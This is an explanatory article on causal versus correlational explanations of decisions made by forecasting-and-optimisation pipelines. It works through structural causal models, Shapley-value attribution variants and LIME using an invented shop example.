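# Causal and correlational explanations of decisions made by learning and optimisation systems

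## The decision pipeline and two kinds of causal question

Many organisations make routine choices with two pieces of software in sequence. A machine-learning model forecasts an unknown quantity, such as next week's demand or the travel time on each road. An optimisation program then uses the forecast to choose an action, such as how much to order, which route to take or what price to charge. Explanations of these choices often report which recorded inputs are associated with a high or low forecast. These explanations are correlational because they rest on which variables vary together in the data. They leave open what would happen if somebody changed one of those variables, which is what a causal explanation describes.

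The difference is easy to miss because correlations can predict well. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, gives the example of boxers, who rarely wear glasses. Someone who boxes probably has good eyesight, so a learned model can use boxing to predict eyesight, even though taking boxing classes doesn't improve it. Similarly, a manager who learns that web visits raised a demand forecast, and then pays for advertising to get more visits, may be mistaking a predictor of demand for a cause of it.

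Work on the problem comes from operations research, which studies optimisation; explainable AI, which builds tools to make model outputs understandable; and causal inference, which studies the effects of interventions.

### From features to outcome

The decision pipeline starts with features, the recorded inputs for one case, whose values together make up that case's context. A predictor (the learned model) turns the context into a forecast, and an optimiser uses the forecast to produce a decision. The decision's outcome then depends on what happens, such as how many customers turn up or how congested the roads are.

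In the standard version, predict-then-optimise, forecasting finishes before optimisation starts. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) illustrates this with a delivery fleet that plans its routes several times a day. A previously trained predictor uses current traffic, weather, holidays and the time of day to estimate the travel time for every stretch of road. A solver takes those estimates as given and returns near-optimal routes. Usually the predictor is trained only to estimate travel times accurately, without regard to the resulting routes.

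In *Combinatorial Optimization Augmented Machine Learning*, Schiffer, Hoppe and colleagues (2026) describe a decision maker who observes a context x and picks a decision y that is feasible in that context, before the uncertain quantity ξ takes its value. The three together produce a cost c(x, y, ξ). The cost therefore depends on a value that neither program had when it ran, and on whether the prediction was too high or too low. In their example, a planner routes lorries using predicted customer demand. If the forecast is 5% too low, a lorry may arrive with too little room and a second one has to make the trip for the overflow, whereas a forecast 5% too high leaves a little space unused.

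The optimiser itself has three parts. Its decision variables are the numbers it may choose, its objective is the quantity it makes as small (or as large) as possible, and its constraints are the conditions that any allowed choice must meet. In a linear program the objective and the constraints involve only weighted sums of the decision variables. A toy problem in a tutorial by Liu (2026), *Decision-Focused Learning*, makes a convenient example. There are two roads to the same place. One always costs 1. The cost of the other varies with weather and travel conditions, and the predictor forecasts it as ĉ. Let w₁ and w₂ be the shares of traffic that go down each road. The program is then:

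minimise 1·w₁ + ĉ·w₂
subject to w₁ + w₂ = 1, w₁ ≥ 0, w₂ ≥ 0

If ĉ is 0.8, the best choice is to put everything on the uncertain road, because each unit moved to the fixed-cost road would add 0.2 to the total cost. If ĉ is 1.3, the best choice is to put everything on the fixed-cost road. The decision changes only when ĉ crosses 1, so the forecast can change a lot without affecting it. Liu writes the general problem as minimising ĉᵀw subject to Aw ≤ b, where ĉ is the list of forecast costs, w is the list of decision variables, and A and b hold the known numbers that define the constraints. Shortest-path, matching and ranking problems all fit this form. In other pipelines the forecast appears in a constraint instead of the objective, as when an order has to cover predicted demand.

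### Structural causal models

Calling anything in a pipeline a cause requires a definition of "cause". Much of the literature takes its definition from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who bases it on the structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable comes about. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines such a model by four ingredients: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; the variables that the model accounts for; a function for each of these that produces its value from its direct causes and background factors; and a probability distribution over the background variables. The functions run only from causes to effect, so their equations can't be rearranged as they could be in algebra.

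Their smallest example has two hidden dice. Observers learn only the sum of the dice and the difference between them. Anyone who learns that the sum is 2 knows that both dice show 1, so the difference must be 0. But if someone announces a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, the difference is 0 with probability 1/6, the same as before. Replacing a variable's function with a constant is called an intervention. Pearl writes this one as do(X = 2), where X is the sum. After an intervention, the variable no longer depends on its usual causes, and every other function stays the same.

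E[Y | X = x] is the average of Y among the cases where X happens to equal x, while E[Y | do(X = x)] is the average of Y if somebody sets X to x in every case. The most common reason they differ is a confounder, a common cause of X and Y that makes the two correlate even if neither affects the other.

Confounding can make a drug that lowers overall survival look beneficial. Bareinboim and colleagues construct an artificial population in which a quarter of the people have a natural resistance to a disease. Resistance usually causes a visible symptom, and doctors tend to prescribe a drug to people who show it. With the drug, every resistant person survives and everyone else dies. Without it, 70% of resistant people and 30% of the others survive. In the population's records, 74% of those who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. But only 25% would survive if a health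 official gave the drug to everyone, compared with 40% if the official withheld it from everyone.

The reversal comes from the weights in an average. Let X be 1 for people who take the drug, Y be 1 for people who survive, and R be 1 for people with resistance. Then:

E[Y | X = x] = Σᵣ E[Y | X = x, R = r] · P(R = r | X = x)
E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σᵣ E[Y | X = x, R = r] · P(R = r)

Both lines average the same survival rates for resistant and non-resistant people, but with different weights. In the records, each rate is weighted by that group's share of the people who took the drug, and the doctors' habits made 74% of them resistant. Under the intervention, each rate is weighted by the group's share of the whole population, which is 25% resistant. On the drug, all resistant people survive and all non-resistant people die, so the survival rate is 74% in the records and 25% under the intervention.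 If resistance had no bearing on who got the drug, the weights would be the same, and so would the averages.

The second formula gives the right answer only if R accounts for all the confounding. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, works through the same three-variable case and points out that the data can't be used to test the assumption that a single variable is the only common cause. Whether the estimate is right therefore depends on the analyst's knowledge of the subject.

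Even without a common cause, a feature can predict an outcome it does not affect, because the outcome may cause the feature. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pressure gauge on an espresso machine. The reading predicts the boiler pressure well, but breaking the gauge and forcing the needle to zero does not change the pressure.

### Three levels of question

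Pearl sorts questions into three levels: observing, intervening, and asking what would have happened. The drug example has an answer at each.

| Level | Question about the drug | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | What share of the people who took it survived? | 74% |
| Intervening | What share would survive if everyone took it? | 25% |
| Asking what would have happened | Of those who went without it and died, what share would it have saved? | 2% |

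Calculating the last figure takes three steps, which Kaddour and colleagues call abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the background from what happened. Someone who went without the drug and died has only about a 2% probability of being resistant. Action replaces the function for the drug with the constant 1. Prediction then runs the altered model forward, and because only resistant people survive on the drug, the result is again 2%. This calculation uses what is known about these particular people, whereas the 25% describes the whole population.

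According to Pearl, a question at one level needs information from that level or a higher one. In his business example, a firm wants to know what would happen if it doubled its price. Sales records alone cannot answer this, because customers will react to the new price, and earlier price rises happened under market conditions that may not return. An experiment could answer it, but even experiments are not enough in general for questions about what would have happened, because researchers cannot observe how patients who received a drug would have fared without it.

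Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost all structural causal models, in a precise mathematical sense of "almost all", data from a lower level leave the answers at higher levels undetermined. More data of the same kind do not help, so something must come from outside the data. *Causal Inference* (2025), which compares three frameworks for this purpose, describes the field as needing assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis. Structural causal models are one way to write such assumptions down, and the potential-outcomes approach common in statistics is another.

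### Explaining the software and explaining the world

Someone who asks why a pipeline chose a certain order or route may be asking either of two causal questions. A system-level explanation is a claim about which inputs or parameters caused the software to return that decision. A world-level explanation is a claim about what would happen if something changed in the reality that the software models.

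In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that earlier work on Shapley values, which divide an output among the features, confused probabilities given an observation with probabilities under an intervention. They use separate variables for the true attribute of an object in the world and the number fed into the algorithm, although the two usually share a name. The numbers cause the output because the algorithm computes the output from them, so finding out what a change in one of them does to the output requires no other causal knowledge. The finding does not show what causes what outside the computer, where the predicted quantity may even be the cause of the features.

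On this view, the software is itself a structural causal model. Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, describes a neural network without randomness in these terms, with the layers and outputs as the modelled variables and the particular input as the background. An optimiser fits the same description, since it takes a forecast, costs and limits as inputs and returns a decision.

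This makes system-level claims testable in a way that claims about patients are not. A tester keeps the context, the trained predictor and the optimiser fixed, changes one input or parameter, reruns the pipeline and compares the decisions. Because the software can process the same case twice, the tester can even see directly what would have happened otherwise. The comparison requires the solver to break ties consistently. In the two-road problem, if ĉ is exactly 1, every split of the traffic is equally good, and a solver without a fixed rule for ties might return different roads on different runs. The tester would then wrongly attribute the change to the input. Liu assumes a fixed tie-breaking rule, and Elmachtoub and Grigas treat the solver as a fixed, deterministic mapping from costs to decisions. Real software may need configuring before this holds, so it is sensible to rerun the unchanged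 case first and check that the decision stays the same.

The world cannot be rerun in this way. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, uses an invented bank to show how widely the two answers can differ. The bank grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Customers with savings above a million also rent a safety deposit box. Every applicant with a box therefore gets a loan, and a predictor trained on past applications might learn the rule "box, therefore loan". If it does, changing the box entry from no to yes in the software makes the prediction yes, whatever the other entries are, and the system-level claim that the box produced the prediction is true. But renting a box does not help an applicant get a loan, because the bank's actual rule does not include boxes. Savings of 45,001 guarantee the loan at any income. Seeing this requires knowing the bank's rule,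 which is a causal model of the world and not part of the predictor.

A better explanation tool cannot recover causal information missing from the data by analysing the predictor more closely. As *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues, an explanation algorithm has only the features, the labels and the learned relationship between input and output to work with. If nobody recorded the true cause of a disease, the algorithm may give the patient's age as the reason for a diagnosis.

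Several authors warn that readers confuse the two kinds of claim. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) calls the distinction between the causal structure of a model and that of the phenomenon crucial but easily overlooked. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) observe that "explanation" in explainable AI generally refers to how a model works, not to how the world works. A shopkeeper or a loan applicant is unlikely to assume this meaning, which adds to the confusion. In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) distinguish scores that show which features a model relies on from scores that show which features to intervene on.

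Which question to ask depends on the purpose of the explanation. An auditor who suspects that a pipeline relies on a forbidden input needs a system-level answer, which doesn't require a model of the economy. A manager deciding where to spend money needs a world-level answer. Karimi argues that the true structural causal model is both sufficient and necessary for explanations of every kind. This follows partly from his definition, which counts an answer as accurate and complete only if it matches what the true model gives. The requirement is also much easier to meet for software, where the true model is the code itself, than for the world. Beckers assumes perfect knowledge of the causal model for the sake of analysis, but concedes that such models are notoriously hard to obtain.

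### A shop that orders by the pallet

An invented shop brings the pieces together. Each week it either runs a promotion (P = 1) or does not (P = 0), and it does so in half of all weeks. The promotion raises both the number of visits to the shop's website, V, and the number of units that customers want to buy, D:

V = 100 + 100P + U
D = 60 + 40P

U stands for everything else that affects web traffic and is usually near zero. V does not appear in the equation for demand, so visits have no effect on what customers buy. Visits and demand rise and fall together because the promotion, a confounder, affects both.

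The shop has to order stock before it knows the demand. News of the promotion reaches the forecasting system too late, so the predictor's only feature is visits, V, and its forecast is 20 + 0.4V. The optimiser's only decision variable is the number of pallets, each of 50 units. It orders the fewest whole pallets that cover the forecast, up to a maximum of three, which is all a lorry holds. The problem would be a linear program if the shop could order fractions of a pallet.

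In an ordinary week with no promotion and U at zero, the website gets 100 visits, and the predictor returns 20 + 0.4 × 100 = 60 units. One pallet would fall 10 units short, so the optimiser orders two, or 100 units. (If it could order fractions of a pallet, it would have ordered 1.2.) Customers buy 60 units, and 40 stay on the shelf.

The owner might ask whether the software would have ordered a different amount had the visit count been higher. The owner can find out by entering another number and rerunning the pipeline. The owner might also ask whether more visits would have sold some of the 40 leftover units. In this example, the equation for demand shows that they would not have. A real owner has no such equation, only the weekly records, in which sales are higher in weeks with more visits.

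## What feature attribution scores measure

Each rerun of the pipeline answers one question. Explanation software more often uses feature attribution, which gives the owner a score for each feature. The scores add up to the difference between this week's forecast and the average forecast. The most widely used form of feature attribution uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among the players.

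A single feature would receive the whole attribution, so the shop's predictor needs a second one. Suppose news of the promotion, P, now arrives in time for the forecast, but training puts no weight on it, so the forecast is still 20 + 0.4V. (The small fluctuation U is left out from here on.) In a promotion week, P = 1 and V = 200, so the forecast is 100 units. Half of all weeks have a promotion, so the average forecast is 80. The scores for P and V must add up to the difference of 20.

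### The Shapley formula

The formula starts from a value function, v(S), which is the forecast to expect from the features in a set S alone. With no features at all, v(∅) is the average forecast. The calculation adds the features one at a time in some order and credits each with the change that occurs when it joins. That change can depend on which features joined earlier, so a feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

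φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. Two features have only two orders, so the formula shrinks to:

φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({2})]

Shapley proved that no other rule meets four conditions, or axioms:

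- Efficiency: the scores add up to the value with all features minus the value with none.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set get the same score.
- Null player: a feature that makes no difference to any set gets zero.
- Linearity: if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) outlines the proof. Any value function is a weighted sum of simple games, each of which has value 1 if every member of a particular group is present and 0 otherwise. In each simple game, the null-player condition gives players outside the group a score of 0, and symmetry and efficiency divide the 1 equally among the group's members. Linearity then determines the scores for the whole sum.

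Lundberg and Lee popularised the method with SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which they introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They proved their own uniqueness theorem for explanations that add up feature by feature. The theorem assumes a rule for turning a partial list of features into a complete input, but does not specify which one.

That choice matters a great deal because a trained predictor can't leave an input unknown. The formula 20 + 0.4V gives no forecast without a number for V, so anyone calculating v({P}), the forecast to expect from the promotion alone, must first decide which visit counts to use.

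A separate, practical problem is that n features form 2ⁿ sets. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. KernelSHAP, which works with any kind of predictor, samples some of the sets and estimates the scores by weighted regression. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate exact scores quickly.

### Three ways to fill in an absent feature

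Write x_S for the known values in the case under explanation, and X_R for the remaining features, which the calculation has to fill in and average over. The three main value functions differ only in where the values of X_R come from:

marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]
conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]
causal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Marginal averaging draws values for the remaining features, X_R, from all records, whatever the values x_S of the known features are. Conditional averaging draws them only from records that match x_S. Causal averaging uses the values X_R would take if somebody set the known features to x_S in the world.

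In the shop, all three agree on three of the four numbers. The average forecast v(∅) is 80. Once V = 200 is known the forecast is 100, with or without P, so v({V}) and v({P,V}) are both 100. Only v({P}) is in dispute, and the formula reduces to:

φ_P = ½ [v({P}) − 80]
φ_V = 20 − φ_P

Marginal averaging draws V from all weeks, so v({P}) stays at 80, P scores 0 and V scores 20. Conditional averaging draws V only from promotion weeks, where it is always 200, so v({P}) is 100 and P and V score 10 each. The causal answer depends on why promotions and visits occur together.

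### A feature that the predictor ignores

Janzing and colleagues object to conditional averaging because it produces scores like the 10 for P. In their example, two features always have the same value, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The predictor f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ returns the first feature. Its output is 1 for the case (1, 1) and ½ on average.

| | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| v(∅) | ½ | ½ |
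| v({1}) | 1 | 1 |
| v({2}) | 1 | ½ |
| v({1,2}) | 1 | 1 |
| Score of feature 1 | ¼ | ½ |
| Score of feature 2 | ¼ | 0 |

Conditional averaging gives half of the credit to feature 2, even though the predictor f never uses it. This is consistent with the null-player condition, which applies to the value function v and not to f. Learning that x₂ = 1 reveals that x₁ = 1, so adding feature 2 changes v.

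Their case for marginal averaging follows from their distinction between true attributes and the inputs that cause the software's output. An intervention on an input, such as the promotion field, leaves every true attribute as it was, so the other inputs keep their usual joint distribution. If Y is the output of the software, then:

E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. Much of the literature therefore calls marginal scores "interventional". The term can mislead, because the intervention changes a field in the input record, not anything in the shop.

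Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal ones only as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing argues that the marginal averages were the correct choice, and that researchers who tried to improve the approximation by estimating conditional averages more accurately made it worse.

Janzing and colleagues also compared marginal and conditional scores on linear models, taking a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from its mean. Over 1,000 runs each on simulated data and on smartphone movement data, marginal scores came closer to this benchmark than conditional ones. This result carries less weight in the dispute than the two-feature example does, and it carries little, because the benchmark is exactly what the marginal formula gives for a linear model. Anyone who rejects marginal scores would also reject the benchmark.

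### Combinations that never occur

Marginal averaging also has a weakness, because it can combine inputs that never occur together. To find v({P}), it combines P = 1 with the visit counts of all weeks, including the 100 visits of a week without a promotion, although the shop has never had a promotion week with 100 visits. The shop's simple formula still gives a sensible number, but a more flexible predictor may return almost anything for inputs unlike its training data. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census records, where marginal averaging can create a husband who has never married. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the example of a driving licence holder under 16.

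*RelShap* (2026) tests how much this matters, using a predictor built for the purpose. On every valid record, the predictor's output depends only on a person's age. A second term affects the output only when the recorded age and life stage contradict each other. As the researchers strengthened this term, KernelSHAP moved more credit from age to life stage. Conditional SHAP and another method that tries to keep to realistic combinations were less sensitive, but about 5% of the combinations they generated were still impossible, and they ranked life stage first in a substantial share of cases.

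Whether KernelSHAP was wrong here depends on the reader's question. The predictor does react to life stage when it receives an impossible record, which matters to someone checking how the software handles corrupted data but not to someone asking about a real person.

The case for conditional scores is that they measure information and avoid records with implausible combinations of feature values. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) argue in *shapr*, which describes a software package for computing these scores, that a model's output for such combinations has little practical relevance. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) restates the f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ example but still mainly uses conditional averages. It interprets the score of the ignored feature, x₂, as reflecting the information x₂ carries about the output, not its place in the formula.

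A second predictor for the shop, 60 + 40P, uses the promotion and ignores visits. It forecasts 60 units without a promotion and 100 with one, which matches the old formula in every week that actually occurs. The marginal scores change from 0 for P and 20 for V to 20 for P and 0 for V, but the conditional scores are 10 and 10 for both predictors. An auditor who needs to know which field the code relies on therefore has to use marginal scores.

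Conditional scores are also harder to compute. The marginal method only reshuffles existing records, while the conditional method has to estimate how the absent features are distributed given every set of known ones. With many features, few or no records will match the known values exactly, so the estimate depends on a further statistical model.

### Direct effects and root causes

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) also bases explanations on interventions, but it intervenes on the feature in the world rather than on the model's input. Setting the promotion field to 1, as Janzing does, leaves the forecast unchanged, whereas running a promotion increases visits, which raises the forecast. Marginal scores leave out this indirect effect by construction, so they give no credit to a root cause that works entirely through other features, as a genetic marker might.

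Their causal Shapley values use the do() value function given earlier and apply do() to the features in the world. In the shop's own equations, the promotion raises visits, so do(P = 1) makes V equal 200 and v({P}) is 100. P and V score 10 each.

These scores match those from conditional averaging, but the causal version can also separate each feature's direct and indirect effects. When a feature is added, its direct effect is the change from putting its value into the predictor while the absent features keep their previous distribution. Its indirect effect is the further change that occurs because the intervention alters that distribution.

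| Order | P direct | P indirect | V direct | V indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P joins first | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| V joins first | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The zero in the direct column for P still shows that the code does not use the promotion field, which is what Janzing wanted to know. The 10 beside it shows that promotions affect the forecast even so.

Heskes and colleagues illustrate the difference with bike rentals in Washington, D.C. They trained a model to predict rentals from the date, the season and the weather, and computed causal scores on the assumption that season may affect weather. Two days in 2012, 10 October and 3 December, both had temperatures of about 13°C and forecasts a little above 6,000 rentals. The marginal scores were nearly the same for both days and attributed the forecasts almost entirely to temperature. But 13°C is cool for October and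 warm for December. The causal scores attributed the forecasts to both season and temperature, and differed between the two days.

They argue that this is closer to how people explain things, citing psychological work on how people make comparisons with what is normal. They had not tested it on users, but they call for user studies. A stronger argument for causal scores is that they can answer questions marginal scores can't, such as how running a promotion affects the forecast.

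### Choosing the order

A year earlier, Frye and colleagues had kept conditional averaging and instead used causal knowledge to give some orders more weight than others. Their asymmetric Shapley values drop the symmetry condition to allow this. The version that favours root causes counts only orders in which causes come before their effects. P then always comes before V, so P gets the full 20 and V gets 0, because the visit count adds nothing once the promotion is known.

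Dropping symmetry makes sense when one feature determines another, because ordinary Shapley values have to split the credit equally between two features that carry identical information, even if one is the source of the other. Asymmetric Shapley values also work with partial knowledge. An analyst who knows only that age comes before education can impose that ordering and leave the order of the other features unrestricted.

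The researchers tried this on a neural network that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race ahead of eight other features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small score under ordinary conditional averaging but the largest score under the asymmetric version, accounting for roughly 3% of the model's accuracy. They attribute the difference to sex being a predictor of several later features, including marital status, occupation and working hours, which would otherwise receive part of the credit.

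But the ordering depends on a preference as well as on the causal structure. Frye and colleagues also allow effects to be put first, which favours immediate causes. In the shop, this gives P 0 and V 20, so all the credit moves from P to V even though the causal diagram is the same.

Heskes and colleagues raise a different objection, using a predictor that computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which returns 1 if exactly one of two binary features is 1, and 0 otherwise. The features are independent and each value is equally likely, so the average output is ½. When the output is 1, ordinary Shapley values give each feature ¼. Now suppose an analyst declares that feature 1 comes before feature 2, with a causal link of zero strength. The data and the predictor are unchanged, but asymmetric Shapley values now give feature 1 a score of 0, because knowing it alone leaves the expected output at ½, and give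 feature 2 the whole ½. Symmetric causal values stay at ¼ each.

The objection is serious when analysts are unsure whether a link exists, because a link too weak to matter can still shift half of the credit. Heskes and colleagues themselves see a use for asymmetric scores when events follow a clear order in time. In the bike data, asymmetric scores put most of the emphasis on season, and the choice between conditional and causal averaging hardly affected them.

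Order has no effect on marginal scores for a predictor like the shop's, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature. Order does affect them in the XOR case, where the features are independent and so marginal and conditional averages are the same. The symmetric and asymmetric versions of marginal values are therefore not identical for every predictor, although *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026), which applies asymmetric values to genetic data, describes them as identical.

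### Four causal structures behind the same records

The causal scores for the shop used its true equations, in which promotions raise visits. The shop's records would fit other causal structures equally well. The shop might launch a promotion whenever its website is busy, a holiday might cause both, or promotions and visits might each lead to more of the other. Heskes and colleagues work through these four structures for a linear predictor that ignores one of its two features. The table below applies their formulas to the shop's numbers, and each cell shows the score of P followed by that of V.

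| Why P and V go together | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric conditional | Causal | Asymmetric causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P affects V | 0, 20 | 10, 10 | 20, 0 | 10, 10 | 20, 0 |
| V affects P | 0, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 20 | 0, 20 | 0, 20 |
| Hidden common cause only | 0, 20 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 0, 20 | 0, 20 |
| Each affects the other | 0, 20 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |

The marginal and conditional columns never change, because neither calculation uses the causal structure. Asymmetric conditional scores can follow the direction of an arrow, but they are wrong when there is only a hidden common cause. P still gets 10 in that case, even though setting P would not change V, and so would not change the forecast. Both causal columns are correct in that row.

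Causal scores need more information. The method of Heskes and colleagues doesn't require a complete diagram, but the user must group the features, order the groups from causes to effects, and state whether the features in each group correlate because of a hidden common cause or because they influence each other. If all the features are in one group, the method returns the marginal scores when the user specifies a hidden common cause and the conditional scores when the user specifies mutual influence. Anyone who reads marginal or conditional scores as effects of changing the features in the world is therefore implicitly assuming the corresponding structure. Flaxman and colleagues similarly observe that "interventional" SHAP matches an intervention in a diagram with no arrows between features, which is seldom how the data were produced.

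### The dispute between marginal and conditional scores since 2024

Rozenfeld tried to settle the matter in 2024 with an argument that the table illustrates. If P affects V, the asymmetric scores are 20 and 0. If V affects P, they are 0 and 20. Averaging the two cases gives 10 and 10, which are the conditional scores. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional scores treat every correlation as causation in both directions at once, and calls the approach fundamentally flawed. On this account, the only problem with marginal averaging is the practical one of poor extrapolation.

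The algebra is correct, but the conclusion follows only if readers interpret the scores causally. For someone who wants to know how much they can learn about the forecast from the promotion field, which isn't a causal question, 10 is a reasonable answer. Rozenfeld also reports a compromise by Chen and colleagues, who recommend marginal scores for staying "true to the model" and conditional scores for staying "true to the data".

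Jullum and colleagues found that almost all the software packages they reviewed compute only marginal scores. They add that the older variant of TreeSHAP, which is meant to compute conditional scores, is often severely biased. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the most commonly used packages compute marginal scores, and *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls them the most common choice. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP compute them by default. An owner who uses a standard package with its default settings will therefore probably get 0 for P and 20 for V.

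Researchers still disagree about whether that default is good. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the choice as controversial. Some researchers keep publishing new methods for conditional scores, while others are extending the causal branch. *Causal SHAP* (2025), for example, learns the causal diagram from the data and uses it to fill in absent features.

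Flaxman and colleagues compared three common SHAP variants, KernelSHAP and two forms of TreeSHAP, in experiments where they knew the true effect of each feature. All three tracked those effects about equally well. None of them was a careful conditional estimate of the kind that Jullum's package provides, so the finding is better evidence about standard software than about the dispute itself.

Sarpong and Commey endorse an earlier recommendation that anyone who publishes Shapley scores should name the version they computed. Readers of a chart with a zero beside "promotion" would then know whether the zero refers to the code or to promotions, though this wouldn't end the argument.

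### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is an older alternative that doesn't use the Shapley formula. It makes many altered copies of the case, runs the predictor on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The explanation consists of the linear model's coefficients, which describe how the predictor's output changes near this case, whereas Shapley scores divide the difference between this case's output and an average output among the features.

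For the shop, LIME could report a slope of 0.4 units per visit and zero for the promotion. This assumes the altered copies vary P and V separately, which again creates weeks that never happen. If the copies kept the real relationship between P and V, the two would always move together and the linear model could not separate them. The user has to decide which neighbourhood counts as local, and Sarpong and Commey treat this choice of copies as LIME's counterpart to the choice of value function.

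Different attribution methods often give different scores for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean both ranked the features in the same order.

### Shares of the forecast and shares of demand

Every score computed so far for the shop, including the causal ones, divides up the forecast. With the correct diagram, symmetric causal values still give V a score of 10, even though visits have no effect on what customers buy. This score is correct because the predictor's formula uses visits.

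Attributing demand itself requires a different value function, E[D | do(X_S = x_S)], which uses the real outcome D instead of the predictor's output. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) calls the resulting scores do-Shapley values. It treats the term as a synonym for the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues, but those average the prediction, and the two can differ. In the shop's promotion week, demand is 100 against an average of 80, so the scores again divide 20 units. Setting P to 1 raises expected demand to 100, whether or not V is also set to 200. Setting only V to 200 leaves expected demand at 80. P therefore scores 20 and V scores 0.

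These happen to match the asymmetric scores for the forecast, but they come from a different equation. Retraining the predictor could change any of the forecast scores but not the demand scores, which would change only if customers behaved differently. To compute the demand scores, the owner would need the equation D = 60 + 40P or an experiment that revealed the same effects. SHAP and LIME need only the predictor and some records to run it on.

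## Why an explanation of a forecast can mislead about the world

In a promotion week, a standard SHAP package gives visits a score of 20 and the promotion a score of 0. The shop's owner might conclude that visits increase sales, and buy advertising clicks in a week without a promotion. If the clicks bring the visit count to 210, the predictor forecasts 20 + 0.4 × 210 = 104 units, and the optimiser orders three pallets, or 150 units. But visits have no effect on demand, so customers still buy only 60 units, and 90 stay on the shelf instead of the usual 40.

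The scores described the predictor correctly, since it adds 0.4 units for every visit, but the owner mistook them for a description of customers.

Researchers make the same mistake as the shop's owner when they claim that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. Sarpong and Commey list this claim and two others from published applied papers: that a feature caused the prediction, and that one more unit of a feature would change the prediction by the feature's score. They argue that no standard attribution method supports any of the three without strong extra assumptions. That is too strict on the claim that a feature caused the prediction, which is about the software and which marginal scores can support if Janzing is right. The claim about one more unit is false even of the software, because visits score 20 in the shop while one more visit adds only 0.4 to the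 forecast.

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42.5% treated the scores as evidence about the real outcome. In leading journals the share was 16.1%. One paper interpreted SHAP scores as showing what drives hotel guests' satisfaction and based advice to managers on them. The reviewers also objected to wording such as "X is associated with higher Y" when Y was the real outcome and not the prediction, so the 42.5% is not a count of causal claims.

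### Confounders and proxies

The promotion in the shop is a confounder, and the predictor attributes its effect to visits. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) shows the same problem in a simulated factory, where models predict the energy that each production batch uses. The number of workers, "personnel", has no effect on energy, but it varies with batch size, which does. Models trained on all the variables still gave personnel substantial weight.

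Zapata Gonzalez compared these models with versions that followed the true causal graph, in which each variable depends only on its direct causes. Both kinds first predicted energy use for 8,000 new batches. They then predicted what energy use would be if every batch size were set to 300, the intervention do(size = 300). The table gives the total absolute error as a percentage of total energy use.

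| Model | New batches, all variables | New batches, causal graph | Size set to 300, all variables | Size set to 300, causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic regression | 0.75 | 0.14 | 42.35 | 0.34 |
| Additive model | 0.22 | 0.15 | 10.22 | 0.41 |
| Linear regression | 0.74 | 9.50 | 41.47 | 6.19 |
| Neural network | 2.01 | 12.64 | 42.26 | 0.60 |
| XGBoost | 3.43 | 3.55 | 11.50 | 0.74 |
| Random forest | 7.81 | 7.64 | 8.66 | 0.68 |

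Accuracy on new batches did not indicate accuracy under the intervention. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, had an error below 1% on new batches and above 42% under the intervention. Its formula was easy to read but used only productivity and personnel, so setting the batch size to 300 did not change the forecast.

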